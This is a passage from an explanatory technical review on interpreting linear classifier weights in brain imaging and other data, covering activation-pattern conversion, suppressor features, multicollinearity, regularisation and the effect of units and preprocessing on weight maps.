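|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns from all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The three sets of weights looked very different, but their patterns were nearly the same. Single-channel correlations did worse than covariances because a correlation divides by the channel's standard deviation. The distractor raised that standard deviation in the upper left corner, so the correlation there dropped even though the signal was as strong as in the lower left.

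The test conditions favoured the conversion. The data came from a linear forward model in which the distractor was independent of the signal. There were also about 16 samples per channel, while most brain imaging datasets have fewer samples than features. The result shows that the conversion works when its assumptions hold and the classifier has enough data.

The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but physics provides a partial check on a map. Electric currents from different parts of the brain add up linearly on their way to the scalp, so a forward model describes how an electroencephalogram (EEG) arises. A single small source produces a smooth, predictable distribution of voltages across the electrodes. A map that no plausible source could produce is therefore unlikely to show where a signal appears.

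Haufe and colleagues used five minutes of EEG from a person with closed eyes. From 59 electrodes, they extracted the five components with the strongest alpha rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles per second. For each component, they searched a model of the head for the single source that best explained its pattern, and then for the one that best explained its weights. The voltages of the sources fitted to the patterns correlated with those patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, while the same correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted to the patterns lay in central and occipital areas, where earlier research had located these rhythms. The sources fitted to the weights all lay at the outer surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had included those.

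This is good evidence that patterns, unlike weights, are physically plausible. But the components came from a method that uses no class labels, so the test does not show that a classifier's pattern locates information about a class.

*Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) is a tutorial on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. In one example, it converts the weights of a discriminant analysis classifier, trained on responses to visual stimuli, into patterns. These were strongest over the back of the head at 100 milliseconds and over the sides at 300 milliseconds, as expected from the order in which the brain processes images. This check is looser than the EEG test because it relies on a general expectation about the visual system.

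### Does the classifier add anything to the map?

In the simulation, the plain covariance of each channel with the class did as well as the patterns, with no classifier at all. For least-squares classifiers, this is no coincidence. Let y be the class label with its mean subtracted. The least-squares weights are

w = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

and multiplying by Σₓ to get the pattern cancels the inverse:

Σₓw = Cov(x, y)

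The same happens with linear discriminant analysis. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so multiplying them by the covariance matrix Σ leaves the difference between the class means. A researcher could get the same map by subtracting one class's average image from the other's.

Haufe and colleagues themselves derive the most important objection to the conversion. They write that least-squares decoding predicts the class better than single features do, but that its pattern is no more interpretable than a feature-by-feature analysis. *cc-Shapley*, which Haufe co-wrote, also describes the conversion as equivalent, for Gaussian data, to regressing each feature on the class separately. This equivalence weakens the earlier evidence from Keller and colleagues. Their converted map of sex differences agreed closely with their separate tests of each location, but two such maps would largely agree whatever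 the data. The agreement still supports the information reading, because the separate tests measure that information directly, but the two results should not count as independent findings.

Haufe and colleagues have two replies. One is that researchers do not always have labels. The alpha components in the EEG test had no class labels to compute a covariance with, so the conversion was the natural way to get a map. This is a good reply, but it does not apply to classifiers trained on labelled data.

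The other reply is that the equivalence is not exact for classifiers that use regularisation or a different training criterion, which includes logistic regression and support vector machines. That is true, but a different map is not necessarily a better one. With ridge, the pattern is

Σₓ(Σₓ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

and the two matrices no longer cancel. As λ grows, the pattern approaches the difference in means multiplied by Σₓ, which spreads it to all correlated features. The two-feature example shows the effect. The plain difference in means there is (3, 0), which is correct.

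| Ridge penalty λ | Weights | Pattern | Correlations with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.05) | (0.98, −0.23) |
| very large | (1, 0) | (1, −0.09) | (1, −0.43) |

With a very large penalty, the score is x₁ with all its noise. The suppressor x₂ has no signal, and the weight map correctly gives it zero weight, but the pattern wrongly includes it because it correlates with that noise. The error looks small in the pattern because x₂ varies little, but it is large in the last column, the version some recent studies report.

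Logistic regression and support vector machines can leave noise in the score too. The support vector machine that cancelled only a quarter of the heartbeat had weights (1, −0.25) and a pattern of about (1, 0.03).

Comparing the class means is therefore a simpler way to find where the classes differ, and it is at least as accurate. The pattern is more useful for questions about a model, such as whether two models with very different weights respond to the same signal. A feature-by-feature comparison of the classes cannot show this, because its result is the same for every model.

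Anyone who maps single features still has to choose between covariance and correlation. Covariance did better in the simulation, but Haufe and colleagues note that it may do worse when large artefacts correlate slightly with the task. This can happen in EEG, which often contains large artefacts such as muscle voltages. Suppose the class label and a brain signal each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is also 0.8. An artefact with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02 with the class has a covariance of 1, so it looks stronger than the brain signal on a covariance map. On a correlation map, the brain signal would look far stronger than the artefact.

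### When a pattern misleads

A pattern from a poor classifier can look convincing. With weights (1, 1) in the heartbeat example, the score is s + 2d. Its sign follows the heartbeat, so the classifier is right only half the time. Yet the classifier's pattern is proportional to (19, 18), which looks like a strong signal at both electrodes. The conversion multiplies any weights by the covariance matrix, so sources of large shared variation dominate the result unless the classifier has cancelled them.

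Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy on new data before deciding whether to interpret a pattern, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* gives the same advice. Low accuracy is a clear warning against interpreting the pattern, but high accuracy does not guarantee that the pattern is clean. The heavily penalised classifier in the table above is right 93% of the time, and its pattern is still not clean.

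*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) gives an argument against converting weights by multiplying them by the covariance. A classifier may put a high weight on the one sensor and time point where the classes are easiest to tell apart, and the multiplication "will blur this important information over all sensors and time points". The paper also gives an argument for the conversion. If a feature has a very high weight but is zero in every sample except one outlier, the conversion shows that the feature hardly matters in the data.

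The blurring matters more for some uses of the map than for others. If neighbouring sensors pick up the same signal, a map of the signal should include them all. The weights are more suitable for finding the few sensors that a device needs.

Converting weights into a pattern also does not separate correlated brain processes. Suppose pictures of faces always come with a louder tone than pictures of houses. The pattern of a face classifier would then include areas that process sound. These areas carry information about the class, so the map is correct in that sense, but it would be wrong to conclude that they process faces. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same problem affects forward models fitted directly and maps of decoding accuracy. Data analysis cannot show whether two processes occur together because of how the brain works or because of the experiment's design.

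Finally, a pattern leaves out features that are informative only in combination with others. *cc-Shapley* makes this criticism of all methods that relate one feature at a time to the class. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips with the values +1 and −1, and let the class be their product. Together the two flips determine the class, but each alone is uninformative and has zero covariance with it. A linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ could not learn this rule, so the problem arises for nonlinear models, which can predict the class perfectly even though every feature has zero covariance with their predictions.

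For linear classifiers, the features that the pattern leaves out are suppressors. The conversion is meant to remove them, but as a result the pattern, unlike the weights, does not explain how the classifier works. In the Gaussian example, someone who saw the pattern (1, 0) might remove x₂ to save money on sensors, which would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%. The four classifiers with the pattern (2, 1) had error rates from 6.3% to 15.9%, and the pattern does not show why.

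### Searchlights

Researchers can also map accuracy instead of weights. In a searchlight analysis, they centre a small ball on each voxel in turn, train a classifier on the voxels inside the ball and record the classifier's accuracy at the central voxel. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting only the accuracy of decoding models as a simple remedy for the problems with weights. Each searchlight classifier uses only the voxels in one small region, so above-chance accuracy shows that the region contains information about the class.

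Unlike a pattern, a searchlight can detect information that several neighbouring voxels carry only in combination. With a suitable nonlinear classifier, a ball containing both coins from the example above would reach perfect accuracy. But the method cannot detect combinations of distant voxels, and it does not show which voxels in the ball matter. A single informative voxel raises the accuracy of every ball that includes it, so it appears on the map as a blob the size of the ball.

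Suppressors also affect the map, though less than they affect weights. If x₁ and x₂ in the Gaussian example were neighbouring voxels, accuracy would be highest for a ball that includes both. The map would still correctly show that this ball contains information and that a ball with x₂ alone contains none.

Weight conversion and searchlight analysis can complement each other. Haufe and colleagues note that the conversion also works inside each searchlight, and that averaging the results gives a smoothed version of the pattern. *Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex* ran a searchlight alongside its map of absolute weights. The searchlight is the safer guide to where information lies, because the study did not convert the weights.

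### How researchers use the conversion now

Brain imaging studies from 2025 and 2026 routinely use the conversion, often on recordings that change quickly. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes training a separate linear classifier on each short window of a trial and plotting its pattern, which gives a series of maps showing where and when the classes differ. Training separate classifiers for different frequency bands also shows in which bands they differ.

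Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, used this approach to study how people choose between a familiar reward and a new option. They recorded MEG from 28 adults, estimated activity across the cortex and trained a ridge-penalised logistic regression at each time point. They then converted the weights and compared the absolute values across brain regions. They write that the conversion ensures that the sequence of activity reflects "genuine physiological engagement". This claim is too strong, because a penalised score can retain noise, as in the table above, and estimates of activity at neighbouring points in the cortex share much of their noise.

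Their comparison over time also depends on which variance is used as the divisor, a choice that doesn't matter for a single map. The theorem divides by the variance of the score, but Yadav and colleagues describe dividing by the variance of the target variable. PennLINC, a brain imaging laboratory, does the same in its online instructions. If the weights double from one time point to another but are otherwise the same, the theorem's pattern halves, while the version divided by the target's variance doubles. Changes in the penalty or in the size of the weights could therefore look like changes in brain activity.

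Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026), in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, applied the conversion to a support vector machine that distinguished children with dyslexia from typical readers. The features were connection strengths, measured as correlations between brain regions' activity over time. Before training, the researchers kept only connections that differed significantly between the groups. That filter would already have removed most pure suppressors, so the conversion mainly corrected the sizes and signs of the remaining weights.

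Several groups apply the conversion to kernel ridge regression, which has no list of weights to begin with. It predicts a person's score from the scores of the people in the training set, giving more influence to those whose brain connections are similar. If αⱼ is the coefficient for training person j and the similarity is the product xⱼ·x, the prediction apart from a constant is

ŝ = α₁(x₁·x) + α₂(x₂·x) + … = (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)·x

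where x₁, x₂ and so on are now the feature lists of whole people. The bracket is an ordinary list of weights, so the model is linear and the theorem applies. Chen, An and colleagues (2024), in *Multilayer meta-matching*, justify the conversion on these grounds. They didn't need to compute the weights, because the pattern is the covariance of each connection with the predictions. This saves a great deal of work. Their 419 brain regions have 87,571 connections, so the full covariance matrix would have more than seven billion entries, while the pattern needs only 87,571 covariances.

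Chen and colleagues adapted models trained on large datasets to small ones, and used the patterns to check whether the earlier training had distorted which connections were associated with the predictions. They compared each adapted model's pattern with that of a model trained only on the full target dataset. The pattern is better suited to this kind of question than a comparison of class means.

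Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and divergent brain–cognition development in early adolescence*, used the same method on 2,949 children who had brain scans and cognitive tests two years apart. A positive pattern entry meant that children with a stronger connection had higher predicted scores. The patterns from models based on a single visit agreed with those from models based on change between visits for some brain networks but diverged for others. However, neither the first scan nor the change in connections meaningfully predicted the change in cognition, so we could learn little about cognitive development from the pattern of a model of that change, even if the pattern looked clear.

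The same caution applies to *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026), in which Han, Wang and colleagues used kernel ridge regression to distinguish self-identified African American and white American participants by their brain connections, with 85.3% accuracy. They also predicted lifestyle measures and compared the patterns. The sleep and ethnicity patterns correlated at 0.48, but the predictions of sleep correlated with the actual values at only 0.06. The two models used overlapping groups of participants from one dataset, so the same large sources of variation could shape both patterns. In the heartbeat example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) give the patterns (19, 18) and (10, 9), which are almost identical in shape although neither classifier works. Some of the similarity between the sleep and ethnicity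 patterns may therefore come from the covariance of the features.

Other studies correlate each feature with the predictions instead of computing the covariance. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* did this for 317 bodily measurements, using predictions for people outside the training set. *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* did it for pairs of electrodes in sleeping people, then gave half of each pair's value to each electrode. It warns that the resulting map shows associations with the classifier's output, not the strength of the local signal. Outside brain imaging, *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applied the conversion to a model of bone strength and similarly warns that the pattern is an association with the fitted score,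 not a causal effect.

The formula also works in reverse. Given a known pattern, W = Σₓ⁻¹AΣ_ŝ gives the weights that extract the corresponding signal. Haufe and colleagues suggest using this to improve training. Researchers often believe that only a few brain areas are involved in a task, and so penalise the weights with lasso. But because this belief is about the signal, the penalty should apply to the pattern instead. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) takes this approach with EEG. It assumes that few sources in the brain differ between conditions and derives the decoding weights from that assumption and the covariance of the data. Because the derivation requires inverting the covariance matrix, the method first shrinks the covariances between electrodes by 1%, mainly to keep the matrix invertible.

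## What do correlated features do to the weights?

The covariance matrix is hard to invert when some features nearly duplicate others, as neighbouring voxels and electrodes often do. Statisticians call this multicollinearity, meaning that a weighted sum of the other features predicts at least one feature almost exactly. Near-duplicates are almost interchangeable, so the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them, and classifiers with very different maps can predict about equally well. Suppressors are a different problem, because a suppressor's large weight improves the predictions and remains large as more data are added.

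### Two features that nearly match

Suppose that two features correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.5 and 0.4 with the target. The features and the target are all standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (A class label coded as +1 and −1 meets this condition if the classes are equally large.) The least-squares weights solve two equations:

w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 0.5

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.4

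The weights are about 0.74 for the first feature and −0.26 for the second, even though the second feature rises with the target. If the second feature were only a noisy copy of the first, its correlation with the target would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Its actual correlation is slightly lower, at 0.4, and the negative weight accounts for the difference.

Ridge with a penalty of λ changes each coefficient of 1 on the left side of the equations to 1 + λ. The table also includes lasso, which minimizes half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and a score that weights both features equally.

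| Method | Weights | Correlation of score with target |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.74, −0.26) | 0.51 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (0.48, −0.03) | 0.50 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.20, 0.11) | 0.48 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | (0.40, 0) | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.46 |

The scores are similar in quality, but the second feature looks harmful, irrelevant or helpful depending on the method. The activation patterns from the previous section agree much better, because multiplying any of these pairs of weights by the correlation matrix gives two positive numbers of similar size.

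If 0.5 and 0.4 are the correlations in the whole population, the minus sign is due to negative suppression and would remain however large the sample. If they come from a small sample, the minus sign may be due to chance. If both correlations had been 0.45, least squares would have given each feature a weight of 0.24.

### The variance inflation factor

How much the weights would vary between samples depends on how well the features predict one another. Let x̂ be the best prediction of feature f from all the other features, and let e = x_f − x̂ be the prediction error. The prediction accounts for a share R² of the feature's variance, and e accounts for the remaining 1 − R².

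Least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore also with e, which is a weighted sum of features. The other features are uncorrelated with e too. Taking the covariance of the target y with e thus eliminates every term of the model except one:

Cov(y, e) = w_f · Var(e), and so w_f = Cov(y, e) / (1 − R²)

In the example, e for the second feature is x₂ − 0.9x₁. Its covariance with the target is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and its variance is 0.19, so the weight is −0.05/0.19 ≈ −0.26, as before. The weight depends only on the small part of the feature that the other features do not duplicate.

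If the target has random noise of variance σ² and there are N cases, the usual formula for the variance of a slope gives

Var(w_f) = (σ²/N) × 1/(1 − R²)

The last factor, the variance inflation factor, is 1 for a feature uncorrelated with the rest and 5.3 in the example. With 100 cases, each weight has a standard error of about 0.20, so the weight of −0.26 is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. If the features were uncorrelated, the standard error would be about 0.09.

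A common rule of thumb is that a variance inflation factor above 10 is severe, which corresponds to an R² above 0.9 when the feature is predicted from the others. Pairwise correlations can be low even when the inflation factor is high. For example, if one feature is the sum of ten independent features with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, but together they predict it perfectly, so its inflation factor is infinite.

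The formula also holds the feature values fixed. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that new samples also bring new feature values, which can increase the variance but never reduce it. The inflation factor is therefore a lower bound on the instability.

### Why near-duplicates get opposite signs

Adding the two equations of the example gives 1.9(w₁ + w₂) = 0.9, and subtracting them gives 0.1(w₁ − w₂) = 0.1. The weights therefore consist of a shared part, which is the same for both features, and an opposing part, which has opposite signs:

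shared part = 0.45 / 1.9 ≈ 0.24

opposing part = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.50

The first weight, 0.74, is the shared part plus the opposing part, and the second, −0.26, is the shared part minus the opposing part. The shared part reflects strong evidence that both features rise with the target. The opposing part reflects a gap of only 0.1 between the features' correlations with the target, but dividing by 0.1 makes it larger than the shared part.

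The eigenvectors of the correlation matrix are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Their eigenvalues are the stretching factors, which are 1.9 and 0.1 when the features have a correlation of 0.9. Each eigenvalue is also the variance of the combination of features given by its eigenvector, scaled to length one. The difference between near-duplicate features hardly varies, so its eigenvalue is small, and least squares divides by that eigenvalue. When the features have a correlation of 0.99, correlations of 0.46 and 0.44 with the target are enough to produce weights of 1.23 and −0.77.

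Ridge adds λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, the shared part falls only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.45/2.0 ≈ 0.23, while the opposing part halves, from 0.5 to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The penalty therefore mainly shrinks the weights along directions where the data are least informative.

Sharma and colleagues extend the argument to longer rows of features, such as measurements at neighbouring wavelengths, whose correlation falls off with distance. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues then change sign most often along the row. Least squares magnifies these eigenvectors, so the weights alternate in sign. On an image, the same effect would appear as fine speckle, which a viewer could mistake for a detailed spatial code.

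### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues tested this account on two large physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconductors, and the target is the critical temperature below which each one loses all electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second has 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid, and the target is how far each particle will move. Its 60 features are six properties of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten different distances in turn.

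They first fitted least squares to 810 materials and 600 particles, ten times the number of features in each case. They repeated the fit on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the existing data. The models predicted well, but many weights had a standard deviation at least as large as their mean.

They then used samples 200 times as large as the number of features. The weights became much steadier, and the models accounted for about 74% of the variance in new cases of both kinds, almost the same as in the training cases. Yet the weights still alternated in sign, which overfitting cannot explain. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses in a material are nearly the same quantity and correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs.

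The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights, although the other features predict it almost perfectly (its inflation factor was around 10,000). By the formula above, its weight has a standard error of about 1.8 in a sample of 810 materials, a hundred times what it would be without the correlations. With 16,200 materials, the standard error is still about 0.4. The inflation factors in the glass data were even larger.

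The alternating weights may still be meaningful. Opposite weights on a mean and a geometric mean amount to a weight on the gap between them, which grows as the atomic masses in a material become more unequal. That inequality might matter for superconductivity. Either way, neither weight alone measures the importance of atomic mass. A reader would have to interpret the two together, and with dozens of overlapping statistics there are many combinations to consider.

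Ridge with a penalty of 0.1 made the weights far steadier and removed most of the alternation. Sharma and colleagues also show that if the definition of the inflation factor is extended to ridge, no feature's factor can exceed 1/(4λ), where λ is the penalty, so a penalty of 0.025 keeps all of them at or below 10. In seven datasets, including some on wine quality and online news, the largest factor was close to that limit over a wide range of penalties.

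A low inflation factor makes a map repeatable but not necessarily correct. As the ridge penalty increases from zero (least squares) to values so large that the map only reproduces the single-feature correlations, the map can change drastically while the accuracy stays almost the same. Sharma and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty with the best test accuracy is not necessarily the best for interpretation, and that there is no fundamental reason to prefer any single value.

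### More features than cases

When features outnumber cases, as in most brain imaging studies, multicollinearity is unavoidable. *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients by Comparison with Linearized Compressing Features* (2024) notes that a combination of other features can then reproduce any feature exactly in the training data. A tiny example with two cases and three features shows what this does to the weights:

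case A = (1, 0, 1), with a desired score of +1

case B = (0, 1, 1), with a desired score of −1

The weights (1, −1, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (0, −2, 1) all give exactly these scores. Each map gives zero weight to a different feature, and the third feature's weight is zero in the first map, negative in the second and positive in the third. The maps differ by multiples of (1, 1, −1), which gives both cases a score of zero. The null space of the data is the set of all weights that give every training case a score of zero, and adding any of them to a classifier leaves its training scores unchanged. Scores on new cases can still differ. For the case (1, 1, 0), the three classifiers give scores of 0, 2 and −2.

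Ridge favors small weights, which determines which of these solutions it gives. With a tiny penalty, it gives (1, −1, 0), whose squared weights add up to 2, compared with 5 for each of the other two. In general, its solution contains nothing from the null space, since such a component would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Ridge weights are therefore always a weighted sum of the training cases, so a ridge map tends to look like the data. If all brain scans in a study are smooth, the map will be fairly smooth too, whether or not the true pattern is.

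Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, showed that a model with correlated features can predict well even when its weights differ from the true ones. They used 50 artificial curves, each measured at 201 points. Every curve was the same parabola multiplied by a different number, plus a little noise. The target was the average of the points, so the true weights were all equal. But partial least squares, a method that predicts from a few weighted sums of the features, produced weights shaped like a parabola, and ridge produced similar ones. Their predictions were almost as accurate as those from the true weights. Because all the curves had the same shape, a single number described each one, and countless sets of weights could recover that number.

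A variant called the fused lasso, which also penalises differences between neighbouring weights, came close to the true flat line. It succeeded because the penalty favours equal neighbouring weights, and the true weights happened to be equal. The data would have looked the same if the true weights had been parabolic.

Schaeffer and colleagues then used the methods to predict the lifetimes of real batteries from changes in discharge capacity at 1,000 voltages. With only 41 batteries for training, the fused lasso gave a map with three clear regions, which they linked to physical processes such as defects in the cathode. Partial least squares gave a more jagged map. On the first set of test batteries, the typical errors were 115 and 116 charging cycles. On the second, the fused lasso did better, with 198 against 217, but the order reversed when they standardised the features first. Accuracy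 therefore gives little reason to prefer the fused lasso's cleaner map.

Removing the null-space component from the fused lasso's weights left every training prediction the same but made the map much harder to interpret. Much of the original map's readable shape therefore came from the penalty. Using this penalty can be legitimate if engineers already know that neighbouring voltages should have similar weights, but the map is then not independent evidence for that belief.

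### Why this also applies to classifiers

Most of these results concern regression, but the problem affects every linear classifier. Moving an amount t of weight from feature 1 to feature 2 changes a case's score by t(x₂ − x₁). If the features are near-duplicates, this change is tiny for every case, so it barely affects any training criterion that compares scores with labels.

The results apply directly to linear discriminant analysis, because its weights are proportional to least-squares coefficients. In logistic regression, the variance of the weights depends on a version of the covariance matrix in which each case counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability, so the ordinary inflation factor is only a guide. Near-duplicate features make this matrix almost impossible to invert too. A case with a probability of 99% counts only 4% as much as one at 50%, so even a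 large dataset of easy cases may determine the weights poorly.

A support vector machine penalises the squares of its weights, so it handles duplicate features much as ridge does. It rarely produces very large weights of opposite sign unless the penalty is weak, but its weight map depends on the penalty just as ridge's does.

Classifiers also allow more sets of weights than regression models do, because they only have to place each case on the correct side of the boundary, rather than match each target value. Many sets of weights can do this, even when the differences between them lie outside the null space.

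### What ridge and lasso do to a group

When two voxels are identical, as in the earlier example, ridge divides the weight evenly between them, while lasso may keep either one. In larger groups, both methods distort the apparent size of a region. For example, one signal might appear in a single voxel and a second, unrelated signal might appear identically in 100 voxels, with both signals correlating at 0.5 with the target.

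Ridge with λ = 1 gives the single voxel a weight of 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25 and each of the 100 voxels a weight of 0.5/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.005. The single voxel is therefore about fifty times as bright on the map. But the group's weights sum to 0.495, so the second signal has about twice as much influence on the score. Thresholding the map would keep the single voxel and discard the large region.

Lasso with a penalty of 0.1 gives each signal a total weight of 0.4. It may put all of the second signal's weight on one of the 100 voxels that carry it. The map then has two equally bright spots and doesn't show that the second signal is widespread. Neither map looks like the data, in which the first signal fills one voxel and the second fills 100.

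The number of nonzero weights is a poor guide to how many features carry the signal, partly because it depends on the penalty and the sample size. When features outnumber cases, lasso need not keep more features than there are cases, so in a study of 40 patients it might keep at most 40 voxels even if thousands are informative.

A lasso penalty can miss features that correlate with the relevant ones. In the support vector machine simulations in *Elastic SCAD as a novel penalization method for SVM classification tasks*, lasso selected these correlated features about as often as irrelevant ones. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, selected them more often than irrelevant ones, at least when only 10 or 50 features were relevant. It is the better choice for someone who wants a short list that still includes whole groups of correlated features, though it can also leave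 out some members of a group.

### Adding up the weights of a group

The total weight of a group of correlated features can often be estimated precisely even when the individual weights cannot. In the example with 100 cases, each of the two weights has a standard error of 0.20, but their sum, 0.47, has a standard error of 0.09. Errors in the two weights tend to have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the sum.

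Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves a general result for q standardised features that correlate positively with one another and not at all with the rest. As their correlations approach 1, the variance of each weight grows without limit, but the variance of their average weight falls towards a minimum of 1/q of its value for uncorrelated features.

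Tsao illustrates this with a classic dataset of 13 cement samples, in which four ingredients predict the heat the cement gives off as it hardens. The ingredients form two pairs, each with a strong negative correlation, so Tsao first reversed the sign of one ingredient in each pair.

| Pair | Individual weights (standard errors) | Average weight (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31.6 (14.3) and −2.3 (15.8) | 14.7 (1.5) |
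| Second | 27.5 (36.8) and 8.4 (38.8) | 17.9 (1.6) |

Nobody could rank the four ingredients from these weights, but both pairs clearly matter.

Group weights also have a more realistic meaning than individual weights, because near-duplicate features rarely change one at a time. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) describes a group's effect as the expected change in the outcome when its features change together.

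Adding the weights of a group of correlated features has conditions that maps of brain regions can easily violate. The features need a common scale, and those that correlate negatively must have their signs reversed first. The group should correlate only weakly with features outside it, which an anatomical border does not guarantee. Adding can also hide a real signal if activity rises in one part of a region and falls in another. The total weight may still reflect noise cancellation, because a whole region can act as a suppressor.

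Many studies combine the absolute values of the weights instead, as Ye and colleagues did for their "key brain regions". Errors of opposite sign then no longer cancel. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the signed weights add up to 0.45, but the absolute values add up to 2.0. A region could rank high only because its features duplicate one another. The penalty in a support vector machine reduces this effect but does not remove its cause.

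A researcher can also merge correlated features before training. In the original example, averaging the two features lowers the correlation between score and target from 0.51 to 0.46, because the average discards the difference between them. Whitening removes the correlations altogether, but it replaces the original features with mixtures of them.

Sharma and colleagues favour selecting fewer features, for instance by dropping those with very large inflation factors. The remaining weights are more stable, but they depend on which features were dropped. In the example, the first feature has a weight of 0.5 if the second is dropped, and the second has a weight of 0.4 if the first is dropped. Either model looks simple, but a feature's absence from it doesn't mean the feature was uninformative.

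### Reporting the range of good maps

Researchers can also report how far each weight could move without making the model noticeably worse. For least squares, there is a simple formula. Suppose that we change the weight of one feature by δ and let all the other weights readjust. They can compensate for everything except the part of the feature that the others do not predict, which has a variance of 1 − R². The share of the target's variance that the model accounts for then falls by

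δ²(1 − R²) = δ² / (variance inflation factor)

In the two-feature example, the best model explains 26.3% of the variance. If we accept any model that explains at least 24.3%, δ can be as large as √(0.02 × 5.26) ≈ 0.32. The first weight can then lie anywhere between 0.41 and 1.06, and the second between −0.59 and +0.06. The second weight could therefore be positive or negative, but the sum of the two weights stays between 0.33 and 0.62. For a feature with an inflation factor of 10,000, such as the atomic radius in the superconductor data, changing the weight by a full unit reduces the explained variance by only 0.01 percentage points.

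Unlike a standard error, which shrinks with more data, this range stays wide as long as the features remain correlated. It is most useful for judging claims about single features. If a weight can change sign with almost no loss in performance, its sign is not safe to interpret. The reader still has to accept the chosen tolerance, since a loss of two percentage points may be trivial in one application and important in another.

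When features outnumber cases, the formula gives no limit, because null-space changes to the weights do not affect the fit to the training data. A researcher must then restrict the size or smoothness of the weights, and the range depends on that restriction. In practice, a researcher can show the maps for several penalties with similar test accuracy and interpret only what they share. This can still mislead if all the maps come from ridge, because none of them has a null-space component. Including a method with a different penalty, such as the fused lasso, gives a fairer picture of the possible maps.

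Schaeffer and colleagues compare two such maps by searching for a change that brings one as close as possible to the other while barely affecting the predictions. The predictions depend on whatever difference remains. In one test, they used the standardised battery data with an artificial target whose true weights were all equal. The fitted weights looked very different from the true ones, but removing nearly all of the visible difference changed the prediction error by only 0.01% of the target's range.

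## How do units, scaling and preprocessing change the map?

A length in millimetres gets a thousandth of the weight it gets in metres, because the numbers are a thousand times as large and the score must stay the same. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives an example from a survey of men's earnings. When height is used to predict the logarithm of earnings, its coefficient is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile.

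Maps that combine several kinds of measurement have the same problem. *A multimodal imaging–based integrative framework for HIV-associated cognitive impairment and treatment response* (Qiu, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) predicted cognitive test scores from brain volumes, blood flow, water diffusion and other measures. One diffusion measure had a weight of 13,408, while blood flow in the amygdala had a weight of −6.6. Diffusion values are tiny in the unit used, so they need a huge weight to affect the predicted score. After Qiu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its feature's standard deviation, the two weights were 0.57 and −0.86, and amygdala blood flow ranked first.

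### The general rule

Many preprocessing steps replace the features x with weighted sums of them, x′ = Tx, where T is a matrix that has an inverse. The score stays the same if the weights change to compensate:

w·x = w·(T⁻¹x′) = (T⁻ᵀw)·x′

The new weights are therefore T⁻ᵀw, where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of T. The activation pattern a describes how the features vary with the score, so it changes as the features do and becomes Ta. Changing a feature's units from metres to millimetres divides its weight by 1,000 and multiplies its pattern entry by 1,000, so a map of the pattern still depends on the units.

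The product wᵢaᵢ of a feature's weight and its pattern entry does not depend on units. For a single score, the products always add up to 1. In the Gaussian example, the weights (1, 2) and pattern (1, 0) give a product of 1 for the informative feature and 0 for the suppressor. The products are not true shares, however, because an informative feature has a negative product when its weight and pattern entry have opposite signs.

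T can also mix features. An EEG voltage is always a difference between two places, and researchers often change the reference point after recording. In the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, subtracting the second electrode from the first gives the new features (s, d). The weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The classifier makes the same decisions, but the suppressor disappears from the map because the subtraction now happens before classification.

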